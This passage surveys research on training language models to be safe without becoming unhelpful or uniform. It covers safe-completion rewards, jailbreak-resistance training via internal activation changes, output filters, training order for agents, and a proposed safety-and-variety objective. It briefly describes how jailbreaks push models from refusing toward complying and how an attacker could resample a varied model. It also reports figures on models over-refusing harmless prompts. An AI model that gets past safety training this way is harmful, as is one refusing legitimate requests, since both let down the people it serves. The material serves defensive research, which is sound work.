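Other researchers have replaced the average in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires statistical confidence that the model meets the limit, since Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with a reference model's, so that a good average can't mask a few very harmful answers. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses chance constraints, which limit the probability of a violation. *Certifiable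 Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

### Safe completions

OpenAI took another approach in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to recognize when to refuse makes its responses depend too much on how a request sounds. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two versions of a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance. Both versions asked for the same information, but o3 answered the technical one in full and refused the blunter one.

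*Safe-completion* training judges the answer instead of the request. The model can answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest an alternative. In reinforcement learning, each answer receives two scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a minor one. An answer can get a high helpfulness score $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. A severe violation therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little.

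For minor violations, though, the product still lets higher helpfulness make up for lower safety. A complete answer with a safety score of 0.7 and a helpfulness score of 1 scores 0.7 overall, while a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 scores 0.6. A strict safety limit would rule out the first answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two models similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. The two had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, but one learned refusals and the other safe completions. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides this one. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

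| Human evaluation | Refusals (controlled) | Safe completions (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer judged more helpful than the other model's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, an automatic grader rated the controlled safe-completion model safer than the refusal model on *dual-use* requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a plain refusal the lowest score.

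The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A count of policy violations alone would not show this difference.

Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers to each of the 9,000 prompts, enough for a rough measure of output diversity. But they graded each answer separately and did not report in their main results how much the four differed. Replacing a stock refusal with partial help could make answers to sensitive requests more varied, or it could produce a new stock answer, such as an apology followed by an offer of a checklist. Both controlled models had safety training, so comparing them could show only which kind of safety training preserves more variety.

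### Keeping harmless answers as they were

A developer can also penalize changes in how the model handles harmless prompts while training it to refuse harmful ones. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) uses this approach to make models resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training.

Instead of writing jailbreaks, their program finds small changes to the model's internal activity that push it from refusing towards complying. It looks for changes with different effects, such as role-play, code or answers in another language. With one of these changes, $v$, in place, the model $\pi$ trains on the sum of two losses:

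$$\underbrace{-\log \pi(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x, v)}_{\text{harmful prompts}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, v)\big)}_{\text{harmless prompts}}$$

The left-hand term makes refusals to harmful prompts more likely. The right-hand term compares the model with the original model, $\pi_0$, at each token of an answer that the original gave to a harmless prompt. The original comes first in the divergence, so this is forward KL, which strongly penalizes giving a very low probability to a continuation that the original was likely to produce.

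This makes the term well suited to preserving variety. However, after the first token it compares the models along only one answer, so it does less to preserve stories that start differently. The term also cannot add variety that the original model lacks, and Chen and colleagues started from tuned assistants, which may already have lost much of theirs.

The table shows the average harmfulness score over seven kinds of attack, the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts refused, and the average score on general tests.

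| Model | Harmfulness under attack | Harmless prompts refused | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 → 4.1 | 5.6% → 12.5% | 79.4 → 76.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 → 4.2 | 10.0% → 19.5% | 63.9 → 63.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 → 5.3 | 1.2% → 4.2% | 58.1 → 57.3 |

General ability hardly changed, but refusals of harmless prompts roughly doubled on Qwen and Llama and more than tripled on Mistral, even though the training data included 1,000 prompts from the same collection as the test. Four competing methods raised these refusals even more on Qwen and Llama. The paper used semantic entropy to measure the variety of the harmful answers that the internal changes produced, and found that a more varied set of attacks gave better protection. It did not measure the variety of ordinary answers.

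How well such a penalty works depends on which harmless prompts are used. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that mixing in general instructions still led to strong over-refusal, while harmless prompts that shared wording with the harmful ones worked much better. If a developer wants to protect stories and advice, the training set probably has to include requests for them.

Other methods limit the safety update itself. *SafeSteer* trains a model to imitate a "teacher" version that refuses nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. Because the training affects only a small set of tokens, the resulting model did not learn to refuse so broadly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the parts of each update that would interfere with general abilities. In one setting, a Qwen model's score for rejecting harmful requests rose from 44.8 to 87.4,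 while its score for following instructions fell only from 64.3 to 63.0. Neither result shows whether the model still gives varied answers.

### Filters outside the model

The method that comes closest to pure filtering leaves the language model unchanged and samples repeatedly until a finished answer passes a separate classifier. Dai and colleagues recommend checking the model's inputs and outputs as well as training it.

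A filter on requests takes less compute but is less precise. It blocks every answer to a flagged request, including safe answers, which is the same weakness Yuan and colleagues criticize in refusal training.

Filtering answers takes extra computation and time. The program has to generate a whole answer and check it before showing any of it, then start again if the answer fails. On the weapon prompt, where only 20% of the model's answers are safe, a program that gives up after four attempts gives a stock refusal 41% of the time. The refusal does no harm there, but on a sensitive medical question it would replace useful answers with the same sentence.

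Classifiers also make mistakes. Shieldstral, for example, misclassified many harmless requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) measures refusals of harmless and harmful prompts separately, with and without an outside guard, so that a guard can't score well just by blocking more of everything. Finally, a filter protects only people who use the model through the developer's own service, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

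Chittepu and colleagues leave the model unchanged, sample several answers and return the one with the highest value of $r - \lambda c$. This improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness and came close to the results of methods that retrain the model. But it favours the answers that the reward model scores highest, whereas a filter can return any answer that passes.

### The order of training

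If safety and helpfulness have separate objectives, a developer can train for one after the other. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested both orders on *agents*, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The 144 simulated tasks were mostly legitimate requests with hidden risks. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how much. An untrained agent guessed the dose and entered it, but after safety training the agent asked the user what the dose should be.

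Plaut trained four open models with DPO for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other, and for both together. To see how much of the safety gain survived, the study compared models trained for safety and then helpfulness (S,H) with models trained for only one of them:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

In the experiments, an average of 84% of the safety gain persisted after later helpfulness training. For example, if helpfulness training alone led to a safety score of 1.0 and safety training alone to 2.5, a model trained for safety and then helpfulness would score 2.26. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted after later safety training.

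Training for safety first therefore seems better if the aim is to keep some safety and some helpfulness. But the order mainly determined where a model ended up on a single trade-off between the two. Across all the training runs, safer models were less helpful, and the change in one score accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. Training for both together followed the same trade-off, even though the training data included agents that were both safe and helpful. Plaut notes that this combined training had far fewer examples. The helpfulness training may also have been weak, which would make safety look more persistent than it is.

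The result may not apply to chatbots. Plaut cites several studies in which later training made chat models comply with harmful requests, even when the new data was harmless. But Olmo 3 Instruct's safety score fell only slightly during a final stage without safety data. Training for variety could be riskier than training for helpfulness, because some methods give extra reward to answers that earlier safety training has made rare. A developer who trains for variety last should repeat all the safety tests afterwards.

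### A combined objective

These methods suggest a way to combine safety with variety. The following objective draws them together, but no one has tested it as a whole.

For each prompt, let $s(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer is safe and 0 if not, and let $q(x,y)$ be 1 if it is good enough and 0 if not. A refusal counts as good enough when the request is dangerous. The target keeps the answers that pass both tests, in the proportions of a varied starting model $\pi_0$:

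$$p_x(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; s(x,y)\; q(x,y)$$

Training then brings the model as close as possible to this target, with a limit $\delta$ on the probability of an unsafe answer to any prompt:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, p_x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s(x,y) = 0\big] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } x$$

$D$ could be the distance used in α-DPG. If the starting model's answers already vary too little, a reward like MARA's could give all the passing answers equal probability instead.

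The target contains no unsafe answers, so a model that matched it exactly would not need the limit. Real models can't match it exactly, and the distances that best preserve variety give only a small penalty for an occasional unsafe answer. The limit has to apply to every prompt because an average of 0.001 over 1,000 prompts would allow a model to give a dangerous answer to one of them every time. Using the same multiplier for every prompt would not be enough either. In the earlier examples, the multiplier that just brings the five-answer prompt down to an unsafe rate of 0.001 would leave the weapon prompt at about 7%.

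A limit on the unsafe rate for each prompt is hard to check. To be 95% confident that a model's unsafe rate on one prompt is below 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 samples with no unsafe answers. Training usually samples only a few answers per prompt, so in practice it could penalize only the unsafe answers that appear in those samples.

Safety and variety should also be tested separately. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out that a model that refuses everything passes all of the paper's safety measures. A variety score, in turn, doesn't detect unsafe answers. A fair evaluation would therefore report unsafe answers to dangerous prompts, refusals of harmless ones, and the diversity and quality of answers to ordinary requests.

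Researchers have tested parts of this objective in combination:

| Tested together | By | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| A safety limit and helpfulness | Dai and colleagues, Peng and colleagues | Variety |
| Refusals and a penalty for changes on harmless prompts | Chen and colleagues | Variety of harmless answers |
| Quality and variety | GX-Chen and colleagues, Kruszewski and colleagues | Refusals and harmful answers |
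| Refusals and variety, by changing prompts or sampling | *Verbalized Sampling*, Howard and colleagues | Effects of training |

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) has a similar form in that it maximizes entropy under a constraint, but it constrains quality rather than safety. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) says that too little research has examined how to make AI safe without making it more uniform.

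### Many samples from one model

Even if a model met this objective, safety and variety would still conflict, because drawing more answers to get variety raises the chance that at least one is unsafe. If each answer has a 0.001 chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 100 independent samples is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%.

| Unsafe rate per answer | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
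|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Variety changes how these failures are spread across prompts. Suppose two models answer each of 1,000 prompts 100 times, and both have an average unsafe rate of 0.001. The first always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and its answer to one prompt is unsafe. The second varies its answers, and each answer has a 0.001 chance of being unsafe. Both models produce about 100 unsafe answers, but the first model's all come from one prompt, while the second gives at least one unsafe answer to about 95 prompts.

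The repetitive model's failure is easier to find and fix. An attacker with a particular dangerous request would usually do better with the varied model, because asking again might work. In this sense, Dhingra is right that safety favours convergence, though mainly for dangerous requests, where few users need variety. A developer can keep answers to those requests uniform and still allow variety elsewhere, as with refusal-gated decoding.

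For ordinary requests, the limit on the rate of unsafe answers should depend on how many answers people will sample. Keeping the chance of any unsafe answer in 100 samples to 1% requires a rate of about 0.0001 per answer. An outside filter that caught nine in ten unsafe answers would reduce a rate of 0.001 to that level, but confirming the lower rate for a single prompt would take about 30,000 samples.
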